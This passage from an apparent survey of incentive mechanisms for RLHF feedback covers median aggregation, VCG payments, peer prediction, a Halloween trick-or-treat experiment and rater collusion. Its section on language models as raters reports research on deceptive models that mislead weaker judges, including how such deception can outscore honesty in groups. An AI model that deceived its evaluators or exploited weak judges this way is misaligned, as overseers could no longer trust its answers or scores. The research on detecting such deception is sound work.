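5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

Taking the median of raters' reports instead of the average limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters report weights on length of 2, 1 and −9, the average is −2 and the model learns to be brief. The median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the third rater reported −900.

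The method also relies on the paper's "hyperrectangle" assumption that policies can reach every combination of feature levels within fixed limits, so raising one feature never restricts another. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly and the number of raters were odd, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature, in which a rater can do no better than vote for what she wants.

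*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies related rules, including issue-by-issue voting and random dictatorship, for people whose preferences are linear in a model's effects.

Real features often conflict. Suppose a reply can be thorough or brief but not both, and the developer chooses whichever has the higher median weight. Three raters' weights on thoroughness are 10, 6 and 12, and their weights on brevity are 8, 14 and 11. The medians are 10 for thoroughness and 11 for brevity, so the model is brief. The first rater prefers thorough replies. If she reports a weight of 20 on thoroughness instead of 10, its median rises to 12 and the model becomes thorough. When features conflict, raters can again gain by exaggerating, because the outcome depends on the size of each median as well as its sign.

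Even under the hyperrectangle assumption the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy choices. Someone who slightly prefers long replies might, by bad luck, look as if she slightly prefers short ones. She can prevent this by answering as if she strongly preferred long replies. But she cares little about the feature, so she gains little. With high probability, the paper's bound on the gain from any lie is

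constant · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor κᵢ is large when the pairs she judged rarely differ in some respect that a policy could vary. Her pairs have to cover all the policies a lie might bring about, and not only the best one.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater roughly halves the bound, but the bound may start out very high. With 1,000 features, each rater would need to judge 100,000 pairs to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1, while InstructGPT's contractors averaged about 800 prompts each.

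The paper also shows that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most about √(d/k) + k·√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of pairs each rater judges. The second term is also multiplied by a measure of how well the raters' pairs cover the best policy. The bound holds both when raters are honest and when they follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Going from 40 raters to 160 halves the first term but quadruples the second if n stays the same. To keep the second term from growing, each rater would have to judge sixteen times as many pairs.

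The first term has a more serious problem, because it comes from a lemma stating that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as the number of raters grows. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 80 per cent of raters give grant information a weight of −1 and 20 per cent give it 10. The average is 1.2, so the policy with the highest welfare includes the information. The median is −1 however many raters take part, so the method leaves the information out. When weights are skewed like this, adding raters and data does not bring the method to the best policy, contrary to the paper's claim.

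### Charging for influence

Payments are another way around the impossibility. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports a reward model and how many members it has. The provider then trains for the highest total satisfaction, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

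Without payments, a group can benefit from lying under most conditions. For example, Sun and colleagues prove that a group that sees some value in every output, but more in some than in others, can always gain by understating the value of the output it likes least, whatever the other groups report. A group can also claim more members than it has.

The proposed remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each group pays the welfare everyone else would have had under the model the provider would have trained without that group, minus the others' welfare under the model it actually trains. Both amounts include the training penalty.

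Ignoring the penalty, suppose the provider can train model X or model Y. Each of the three members of a small group values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.4. Each of the seven members of a large group values X at 0.3 and Y at 0.6. If both groups report honestly, the total value is 4.8 for X and 5.4 for Y, so the provider trains Y. The small group pays nothing, because the provider would have trained Y without it, and gets a total value of 1.2 from Y.

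If the small group claims five members, X wins by 6.6 to 6.2. The group's real value rises to 2.7, but it has to pay the 2.1 that the large group lost. That leaves it with 0.6, half of what it would have had if it had reported honestly. The charge is based on the harm to others, and the group's claims affect the charge only by changing which model is chosen, so inflating its size brings no discount.

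Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small open language model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second task, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other cared about overall summary quality. A group that exaggerated its size or its differences from the other group got a model it liked better, but once the researchers subtracted the payments, honesty was its best choice in every case they reported. The groups were simulated, however, and tried only these two kinds of lie. The provider also chose from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

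Computing the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group, so 40 groups require 41 runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can estimate the missing models from checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees honesty. Or it can shorten the extra runs, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative charges, meaning the provider pays the group. A formula that needs much less computation is unlikely, because for common versions of the training rule, any other payment that keeps groups truthful can differ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

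Charges seem workable for customers who already share a training bill, but they suit hired annotators much less well. An annotator who earns cents per comparison cannot pay a charge of thousands of dollars, and she would first have to put a dollar value on how the model behaves. The mechanism also lets rich participants get their way, because a company that stands to gain more than everyone else combined would lose can report this honestly, pay the charge and get the model it wants.

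### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid payments by making influence itself the reward. Training runs in rounds, perhaps weekly. In each round, every rater reports how likely she thinks it is that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of the reports. Customers then use the model, and the system learns from their experience which answer was really better. It updates each rater's weight by the rule

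new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how harshly it punishes mistakes.

Under squared error, a rater who wants as much weight as possible does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks A has a 70 per cent chance of being better, her expected squared error is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1 to push harder for A. With five raters and 100 rounds, the paper's formula gives an α of about 0.12. With those errors in every round, an honest rater would end up with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerated like this.

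Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the extra squared error compared with following the single most accurate rater from the start. Under their scheme, total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round falls towards zero. This does not happen when all raters are weighted equally, because the best rater never gains influence. They confirmed this pattern in a simulation with randomly generated preferences and outcomes, which tested the weights but not whether people would be honest.

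Hao and Duan also prove that the median is not truthful in their setting, although it is in Moulin's, because their raters want something different. Moulin's rater wants the outcome to be close to her ideal, so the rater at 0.8 gains nothing by reporting 0.4. Hao and Duan's raters want the system to choose their own report, so they all try to guess the median. In equilibrium they all report the same point, which may have nothing to do with anyone's opinion.

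Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people who manipulate feedback usually care about how the model turns out, not about weight for its own sake. Such a rater could report honestly for 99 rounds to build up weight and then lie in the last round, when she has no future weight to lose.

The scheme also works only if the true answer becomes known later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the example of the navigation app Waze, which continuously collects feedback on routes and traffic. The condition may be realistic there, because drivers soon find out whether a road was blocked. On questions of taste or politics, the later answer is just what most customers liked, so the scheme would count the student who needs grant information as inaccurate and give that student less weight.

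### What raters know and how much they can move

Some lies take much more knowledge than others. To move an average by exaggerating, a rater only needs to know which way to push it. To exploit a Borda count, she has to know which answer is the main rival to her favourite, and she needs a chance to vote against it. For the lie about semicolons, she has to find a feature that nobody else cares about, know which answers have it, and know the other raters' weights almost exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but hired annotators often have little reason to learn it, and they usually don't choose which pairs they see.

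A rater who wants a model to favour one company can say she prefers whichever answer flatters that company and label everything else honestly. The theorems show that such lies can benefit the rater, but not how many raters tell them.

Raters may not always have a preference to lie about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no real preference, especially on complex questions about values. A rater with no view has no reason to misreport, and strategyproofness has no clear meaning for her. But her answers can still make lying easier for others. Random answers shrink the lead of the option that honest raters prefer, so a liar needs fewer false votes to overturn it.

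A single lying rater has less influence as the number of raters grows, though she may still exaggerate, since she loses nothing by it. The damage becomes serious if many raters independently exaggerate in the same direction. However, the guaranteed worst-case loss from strict strategyproofness rises towards 100 per cent as raters are added. Strict strategyproofness is therefore hardest to justify where a large crowd judges the same question.

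But only a small fraction of the raters may judge a given subject. If each prompt goes to one contractor and only three prompts mention a certain medicine, one person may supply every direct judgement about it.

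## Paying raters for agreement when the right answer is unknown

The company can use check items to reward accuracy only when it already knows the answer. For many questions, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, nobody knows the answer. The company can still compare a rater's label with other raters' labels for the same item. Peer prediction, which economists and computer scientists have studied since the mid-2000s, pays raters based on that comparison.

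Paying raters for agreement works because two people who read the same item carefully tend to judge it similarly, so one rater's honest impression is evidence about what another will report. But raters can also agree without reading the item.

### Paying for a match

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays each of two raters a fixed prize whenever their labels match. Suppose two raters label chatbot replies "yes" (safe) or "no" (unsafe). Half the replies are safe, and each rater sees the right label with probability 0.8, independently of the other. If both report honestly, they match when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), so each earns 0.68 of the prize on average.

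Honesty is an equilibrium here, because a rater who sees "yes" expects an honest peer to say "yes" with probability 0.68. But if both raters always say "yes", they match every time and earn the full prize without reading the replies. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on the replies.

If 90 per cent of the replies are safe, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. A rater who judges a reply to be a "no" is more likely to have misread a safe reply (0.69) than to have found an unsafe one (0.31). She expects an honest peer to say "yes" with probability 0.62, so she says "yes" too, and the company loses the rare reports of unsafe replies that it most wants.

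Output agreement has worked well in practice. In the ESP Game, two strangers online label the same picture and score when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, treat the game's success as a paradox, since it seems to need none of the assumptions that more sophisticated schemes make. It may work partly because strangers who can type any word have little to coordinate on except the picture. They could coordinate much more easily without looking at it if they only had to choose between "yes" and "no".

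### Scoring the prediction that a report implies

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser solved the problem of the rare opinion in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their rule treats each report as a forecast of what a peer will say. When 90 per cent of replies are safe, "yes" counts as a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 0.78, and "no" counts as a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 0.62. The company calculates these probabilities, so the rater only has to give her label.

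The company then applies a proper scoring rule, which makes honest forecasts pay best. One based on squared error, the measure in Hao and Duan's scheme, is

score = 1 − (x − f)²

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the peer says "yes" and 0 otherwise. If the rater's real belief is p, her expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − f)²

and the last term vanishes only when f equals p. A rater who sees "no" therefore does best by saying "no", even though she expects her peer to disagree. The incentive is weak, however. A false "yes" costs her only about 0.03 points, so each point has to be worth about $3.50 before the lie costs her 10 cents.

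To calculate the forecasts, the company has to know how common each label is and how accurate the raters are, and the raters have to share these beliefs. Economists call these shared beliefs a common prior, which is hard to establish for items that nobody has labelled yet.

The uninformative equilibria also remain under this rule. With balanced labels, "yes" counts as a forecast of 0.68. Raters average 0.78 points if they are all honest, but get 0.90 if they all always say "yes". Miller and his co-authors expected honesty to prevail anyway, because raters have few chances to communicate and many people think lying is wrong. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) instead changes the payments so that honesty earns more than the other equilibria. This version works only for two labels, and the company still has to know the prior.

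### Asking raters to forecast the crowd

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) works without the company knowing the prior. Each rater gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the raters will give each answer. If she answers k, her score is

log(xₖ / yₖ) + α · Σⱼ xⱼ log(zⱼ / xⱼ)

where xₖ is the share of raters who gave answer k, yₖ is the geometric average of the shares they predicted for it, and zⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards answers that are more common than the crowd predicted. The second part penalises bad predictions, with a weight of α.

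Honest answers tend to be surprisingly common because people treat their own impression as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a large crowd of raters, each right 80 per cent of the time, judges whether a reply is safe. The reply is safe, and safe and unsafe replies are equally common. About 80 per cent of the raters think it is safe and predict that 68 per cent will answer "yes". The other 20 per cent think it is unsafe and predict that only 32 per cent will answer "yes". The geometric average of these predictions is 58.5 per cent, well below the actual 80, so a "yes" earns log(0.80/0.585), or 0.31, while a "no" earns −0.62.

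A rater doesn't know that the reply is safe, but if she sees "yes", she thinks it is safe with probability 0.8. She then expects to score 0.13 by saying "yes" and −0.43 by saying "no". If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, both parts of the score are zero. Honest raters average 0.13 on the first part and lose α times that amount on the second, so they score higher than raters who all say "yes" as long as α is below 1.

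The raters still need a common prior. Prelec's theorem also assumes an infinite crowd, whereas a labelling company may hire only one or two people per item. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes adapted the method to small groups in 2012. But a year later, Dasgupta and Ghosh pointed out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that raters in this version earn the highest possible payment when they all give the same report.

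### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own scheme uses the fact that a rater usually labels many items. If two raters always say "yes", one's label for the first item matches the other's label for the first item, but it also matches her label for the seventh. Raters who read the items agree more often about the same item than about different ones. The scheme therefore pays

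agreement on the same item − agreement on different items.

In the balanced example, honest raters agree 68 per cent of the time on the same item and 50 per cent of the time on different items, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss coins also average zero, even if the coins are biased towards the more common label.

Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, use a version of this rule to price hospitals' labels for medical images. For N items, with labels aᵢ from one rater and bᵢ from the other, the payment is

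(1/N) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = bᵢ] − (1/(N(N − 1))) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ 1[aᵢ = bⱼ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Suppose one rater labels four items yes, yes, no, no and the other labels them yes, no, no, no. They match on three of the four items and on five of the 12 pairs of different items, so the payment is 0.75 − 0.42, or 0.33. If the first rater had said "yes" to everything, she would have matched on one item in four and on three of the 12 pairs, and earned exactly zero.

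Dasgupta and Ghosh's analysis implies that two raters with accuracies p and q, labelling items of which a share s are really "yes", earn on average

2s(1 − s)(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

A rater's pay rises with her own accuracy as long as her peer does better than guessing. If reading costs her 10 cents in effort and raises her accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, a full point has to be worth at least 0.10/0.18, or 56 cents, to cover that effort. At that rate a careful rater averages 10 cents per item and a guesser averages nothing.

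The incentive weakens when one label is rare. If 90 per cent of the replies are safe, honest raters earn only 0.065 of a point, and the value of a point has to rise to $1.54. Individual payments can also be negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment to avoid this, but then even a rater who guesses earns 56 cents per item in the balanced case.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, though raters who all swap "yes" and "no" earn the same. Answering without reading the items is also an equilibrium, because reading earns a rater nothing if the peer ignores the items. They prove that it is no longer an equilibrium if each rater has any chance of being compared with a trusted, careful rater. The company doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

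That result is less useful than it sounds, because the company has to raise the payments until reading is worth the effort. If the chance of meeting a trusted rater is 1 per cent and everyone else skips the reading, a rater who reads earns an average of 0.0018 of a point more, so a point has to be worth about $56.

The theorem also assumes that the items look alike before anyone reads them. Suppose raters can tell at a glance that some items are hard, and even careful reading gives only 0.6 accuracy on those. Two honest raters then each earn 0.02 of a point on average, or about a cent at 56 cents a point, for 10 cents of effort, so they will skip the hard items. Raters' errors also have to be independent, and they aren't if the raters consult the same chatbot.

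Exact matches are a crude measure when there are more than two labels. On a five-point scale, a rater who honestly gives a 4 may often meet a peer who honestly gives a 5. In Correlated Agreement, which Victor Shnayder, Arpit Agarwal, Rafael Frongillo and David Parkes proposed in 2016, two labels count as agreeing if they appear together on the same item more often than chance would produce:

P(a, b) > P(a) · P(b)

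The scheme again subtracts agreement on different items. With two labels and raters who do better than guessing, it reduces to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. With more labels, honesty pays more than any strategy that ignores the items, but a rater may earn just as much by merging labels that follow the same pattern, such as 4 and 5. Unless the company already knows the pattern, it also needs enough items to estimate it.

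### Mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, show that these schemes share a common principle. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about another. If X is what a rater saw, Y is her peer's report and f is anything she might do to X before reporting it, then

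I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A rater who ignores the item, merges labels or adds random errors cannot make their report more informative about another rater's report. If a company pays raters according to the mutual information between their reports, they therefore never earn more by distorting what they saw.

One way to measure mutual information is to compare how often each pair of labels occurs with how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated. In the balanced example, honest raters both say "yes" 34 per cent of the time, both say "no" 34 per cent of the time, and disagree in each of the two possible ways 16 per cent of the time. Unrelated reports would produce each combination 25 per cent of the time. The four gaps are 0.09 each, and half their sum is 0.18, which is Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

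Shannon's original measure of mutual information is the average of log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))), which is 0.066 here. With a logarithmic score, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's rule pays this amount, apart from a term that the rater's report cannot change. The 0.13 in Prelec's scheme is also mutual information. It measures how much a rater's answer reveals about the truth of the item beyond what a peer's answer does.

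A rater who starts to shirk loses a larger share of her pay under Shannon's measure than under Dasgupta and Ghosh's. If she reads half the items and guesses the rest, her pay falls by about three-quarters under Shannon's measure, from 0.066 to 0.016, and by half under Dasgupta and Ghosh's, from 0.18 to 0.09.

Kong and Schoenebeck also design strategyproof schemes, but their proof assumes infinitely many similar questions. Even under that assumption, if all of a rater's peers ignore the items, she earns nothing no matter what she reports, so the payment gives her no reason to read them.

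Some questions are one-offs, such as whether a particular policy would reduce unemployment. For these, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last forecaster has seen the most, so her forecast stands in for the truth, and the others are paid more the closer their forecasts are to hers, compared with the forecast just before theirs. The last few people get a flat fee instead, because their forecasts could sway hers too much. If nobody adds information, nobody earns money from the scoring. The proof requires a common prior, a large pool of informed people and errors that are independent once the truth is fixed.

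### The Halloween experiment

The theorems show which equilibria exist and what they pay, but people may not choose the honest one. Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled test in 2014, with 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers. Each player received a sweet from one of two equally likely houses. M&M's made up 20 per cent of the sweets at one house and 70 per cent at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. The players then told a clown which sweet they had received, and he paid them based on their own and the other players' claims.

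Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each player earned $1 plus her average payment per round. The payment rules came from Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, whose scheme includes Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's as a special case.

| Payment rule | Payment if all are honest | Payment if all ignore their sweets and coordinate | Games that ended in this coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
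|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer; matching on "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 for "M&M's", $1.20 for "gummy bears" | 46% on "M&M's" | 5% at most |
| One peer; both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
| Three peers; identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| Three peers; identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

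A player who receives M&M's and reports M&M's might be honest or might be coordinating, so Gao and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from her whole sequence of reports. A simpler method gave almost the same results. Under the second rule, the two uninformative equilibria paid the same, but players favoured the one in which everyone reports gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they had chosen it deliberately after realising that gummy bears were the more likely sweet.

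The last two rules removed the reward for identical claims. This stopped most of the coordination but didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15 to 20 per cent under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao and colleagues suggest that the peer payments prompted players to look for strategies they would not otherwise have considered.

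The experiment is good evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other. It is weaker evidence about labelling, because the players learned which sweet they had without effort, whereas peer prediction is meant partly to make labellers read the items. Labellers also rarely see each other's reports or meet the same peer 20 times. The flat-pay group differed from the others in having no partners as well as no incentive to lie. Subtracting agreement on different items would have cut the payment for always saying "M&M's" to zero, but none of the rules did this.

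Other tests have had mixed results. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices in 2012, and those given a Bayesian Truth Serum incentive admitted to more of them than a control group did. That suggests greater candour, although nobody could check the admissions. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on an online polling platform. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues tried peer prediction for long-term forecasting in 2020. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), every group in their Mechanical Turk trial had a higher average error than random guessing would produce, so the trial is weak evidence about the payments' effect.

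### Language models as raters

A strong language model may be able to fool a weaker one that judges its answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) instead have the weaker model predict what a third model will answer. The model being evaluated scores well if its answer improves that prediction.

The models being tested are the participants, and the predicting models are the experts. Participant s gives answer Aₛ and receives the score

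Σₜ Σⱼ [ log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ) ]

where Pⱼ(Aₜ) is the probability that expert j gives to participant t's actual answer, and Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) is the same probability after the expert has seen Aₛ. To learn how the participants usually answer, the expert also sees their answers to three earlier questions. If participants behaved like the two raters with 0.8 accuracy, an honest answer would raise the probability of a matching answer from 0.50 to 0.68 and lower that of a conflicting one from 0.50 to 0.32. The average score would be 0.066, Shannon's mutual information again.

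Qiu and colleagues prove that when participants share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. Models trained on different data may not share a prior, so a second theorem allows their beliefs to differ within limits. This theorem requires a large pool of participants and experts drawn from the same population, and it shows only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium.

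In the training experiment, the researchers damaged Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it with direct preference optimisation on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth of the participants' size. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using ratings from a conventional judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. The researchers had the right answers to the 37,079 questions but used them only to measure accuracy.

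They also tested whether the scores could separate honest models from copies told to give false but convincing answers. Conventional judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction separated the two groups better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The pattern also held for a model that had learned from ordinary RLHF to mislead people, without being told to.

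Qiu and colleagues explain this by how much the expert relies on the answer it sees. A strong expert can often work out the solution itself, so another model's answer barely changes its prediction. A weak expert has less to go on, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one does more harm. This is plausible, but their head-to-head comparisons do not fit it neatly and show that size is not the only thing that matters. A 7-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a much smaller model higher on 81 per cent of questions, among the best results in the table. When a 3-billion-parameter expert judged a larger model from the same family, the figure was only 44 per cent, which is worse than chance.

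Detecting lies is also different from detecting mistakes. Across individual answers, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A conventional judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24, the highest of any method. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, but that doesn't explain why one is negative. A developer with a competent judge may do better by having it grade answers directly.

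The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 within mathematics, 0.02 within the humanities and −0.56 within general knowledge. The method is therefore least reliable on some of the questions hardest to check by other means.

None of these experiments tests the incentives very hard. The deceptive models were not trying to raise their peer-prediction scores, and the training used a fixed set of answers, so the model could not search for new ones that would exploit the expert. The theorems also cover only a model that deceives alone. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a model that switched from honesty to deception still lowered its own score on the whole, even when three of the four were deceptive.

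## Collusion between raters

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule makes careful honesty an equilibrium, so a rater loses money if she alone stops reading. But two raters who change their behaviour together can both earn more.

Colluding raters coordinate their reports to raise their joint gain, which is their total pay plus the value they place on the finished model's behaviour, minus the cost of their effort. Some members can lose from the coordinated reports themselves, because the others can compensate them. Moulin's median is strategyproof, but raters can still gain by paying each other to misreport. In the earlier example, three raters wanted caution levels of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and the median was 0.4. If the rater at 0.8 pays the rater at 0.3 to report 0.7, the median rises to 0.7, which is 0.3 closer to her ideal and 0.3 further from his. Both can gain from the deal if she would pay more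 for that change than he would need to accept it.

Raters can collude explicitly, for example in a group chat where one proposes a rule and the others accept it. They can also converge on an easy strategy without communicating, as players in the Halloween experiment did when they all reported gummy bears. An outsider can also offer raters who have never met money for a particular answer. A company may learn of a group chat from an informer, or of a bribe from someone who refused it, but tacit convergence leaves no messages to find.

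### Swapping the labels

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards two raters for how often they agree on the same item, minus how often they agree on different items. If half the replies are safe and honest raters are right 80 per cent of the time, they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both reverse every answer, they agree as often as before and still earn 0.18, but the company gets labels that are wrong 80 per cent of the time.

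*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a company cannot always stop raters from agreeing to swap labels by changing the payment rule. If the company doesn't know the prior (how common each label is and how raters' judgements are related), then under any payment rule there are cases where raters earn at least as much by swapping labels as by reporting truthfully.

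The proof compares two situations that produce the same reports. Suppose 90 per cent of replies in batch A are safe, and 10 per cent in batch B. Honest raters on batch A and raters who swap labels on batch B both say "yes" to 74 per cent of replies. Each combination of reports is as likely in one case as in the other, so any rule based on reports alone pays the same on average in both. Likewise, swapping on batch A pays the same as honesty on batch B.

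Now suppose that honesty always paid more than swapping. Then

honesty on A > swapping on A = honesty on B > swapping on B = honesty on A.

Honest reporting on A would have to pay more than itself, which is impossible. The argument also applies to rules that ask raters to forecast each other's answers.

In practice, swapped labels are probably a minor threat. A rater who swaps while her peer is honest earns −0.18, and if both swap, they earn no more than they would by being honest, so they would need some other motive, such as damaging the model. With five labels, they would also have to agree on one of 119 relabellings. Kong and Schoenebeck call these equilibria unnatural and risky. A few check items would also expose swappers, who get only 20 per cent right.

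Kong and Schoenebeck therefore accept relabelling and try to make every other strategy pay less than honest reporting. In their Disagreement Mechanism, each rater gives a label and forecasts the other raters' labels. She earns more by agreeing with her peers, but the group earns more when raters with different labels make different forecasts. Raters who share a plan can predict each other better, so each has a reason to move her forecast closer to the others', which lowers what they all earn.

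Honest raters then earn as much as they would if they all relabelled their answers in the same way, and strictly more than in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy. Raters who use different strategies from one another may earn slightly more than honest raters, but this advantage shrinks to zero as the group grows. These results assume that each rater learns only one thing about the item.

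### Shared cheap cues

Raters usually notice several things about an item, some of them without effort. Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers and report "first" or "second", and the longer answer comes first half the time. If both always pick the longer answer, their reports match every time on shared items and half the time on different items. They earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the honest payment.

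At 56 cents a point, picking the longer answer pays 28 cents per item for almost no effort. Reading carefully and answering honestly pays 10 cents, which only makes up for the effort of reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, but they assumed that items look alike before anyone reads them. That assumption fails here because raters can see which answer is longer without reading either one.

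Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that the problem goes beyond this payment rule. They consider any rule that works for three or more raters without knowledge of how their judgements are related. They prove that for every such rule there is a situation in which all the raters would be better off using a cue that takes little effort to observe than telling the truth.

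Suppose raters can observe a cue without effort, and reports based on it match one another as often, and in the same pattern, as careful judgements do. Payments depend only on the reports, so raters who follow the cue earn as much as they would by reporting truthfully. They also save the effort of reading, so every rater prefers to follow the cue.

This is a claim about what can happen, and raters may find it hard to coordinate on a cue such as length. If length is unrelated to quality, a rater who rates by length while her peers rate honestly earns zero, so she has reason to do it only if she expects enough others to do it too.

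A fairly small share of raters is enough to make picking the longer answer more profitable than rating honestly. Let x be the share who pick the longer answer, and suppose the company pairs raters at random. Picking the longer answer earns 0.50x points on average, and honesty earns 0.18(1 − x) points minus the cost of effort. If the company pays $1.11 a point, twice the minimum, effort costs 0.09 points, and picking the longer answer becomes the better choice once x passes 13 per cent. Higher pay raises this threshold, but never above about 26 per cent.

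Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory, formalises this kind of drift by letting strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. Victor Shnayder, Rafael Frongillo and David Parkes used it in 2016 to test payment rules, with models estimated from peer grades in online courses. Newer rules led to honesty from a wider range of starting mixes of strategies than older ones. That is encouraging, but the result depends on which strategies the simulation includes, and a rule can look robust simply because no simulated student grades by length.

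### Payments designed against collusion

Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings looked for payments under which collusion would not be an equilibrium, computing them numerically instead of using a standard scoring formula. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, honesty is then in most situations the only equilibrium in which all raters follow the same fixed strategy. Randomized strategies could still form other equilibria.

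The company also has to know the prior, and the raters have to make their plans before they see the items. If they can coordinate after seeing the items, there are always several equilibria, even when raters cannot pay each other. A group chat in which raters discuss the items is therefore harder to defeat than a plan made in advance.

Removing a bad equilibrium also does not help much if raters cannot find the good one, as the Halloween experiment showed.

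*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* instead leaves the bad equilibria in place and makes truth focal, meaning that honesty pays strictly more than any of them. This requires two labels, a known prior, and one label being more common than the other. If the labels are equally common, swapped reports look exactly like honest ones, and knowing the prior does not help. But if the company knows that 90 per cent of replies are safe, a "yes" rate of 26 per cent instead of 74 would reveal the swap.

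The company can also tell raters that honesty pays best. The players in the Halloween experiment knew the payments, but nobody pointed out the honest equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* argues that a real surveyor would have every reason to mention it. The claim would be false if picking the longer answer paid 0.50 and honesty paid 0.18.

### Trusted labels and known cues

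Most companies can get trusted labels for some items. They might use these to supplement peer payments, but Gao and colleagues argue that it is better to drop the peer payments altogether. Their scheme checks each item with some probability p, pays the rater according to the trusted label if it does, and pays a flat fee otherwise. Honesty then becomes worthwhile whatever the other raters do, once

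p · (expected check payment for reading − expected check payment for the cue) ≥ cost of reading.

Suppose the trusted expert is always right, and the company scores a rater against the expert by the usual rule, agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items. A careful rater earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on a checked item, and a rater who judges by length earns nothing. If a point is worth $1 and reading an item costs the rater 10 cents, the company has to check at least a third of the items to cover the cost of reading.

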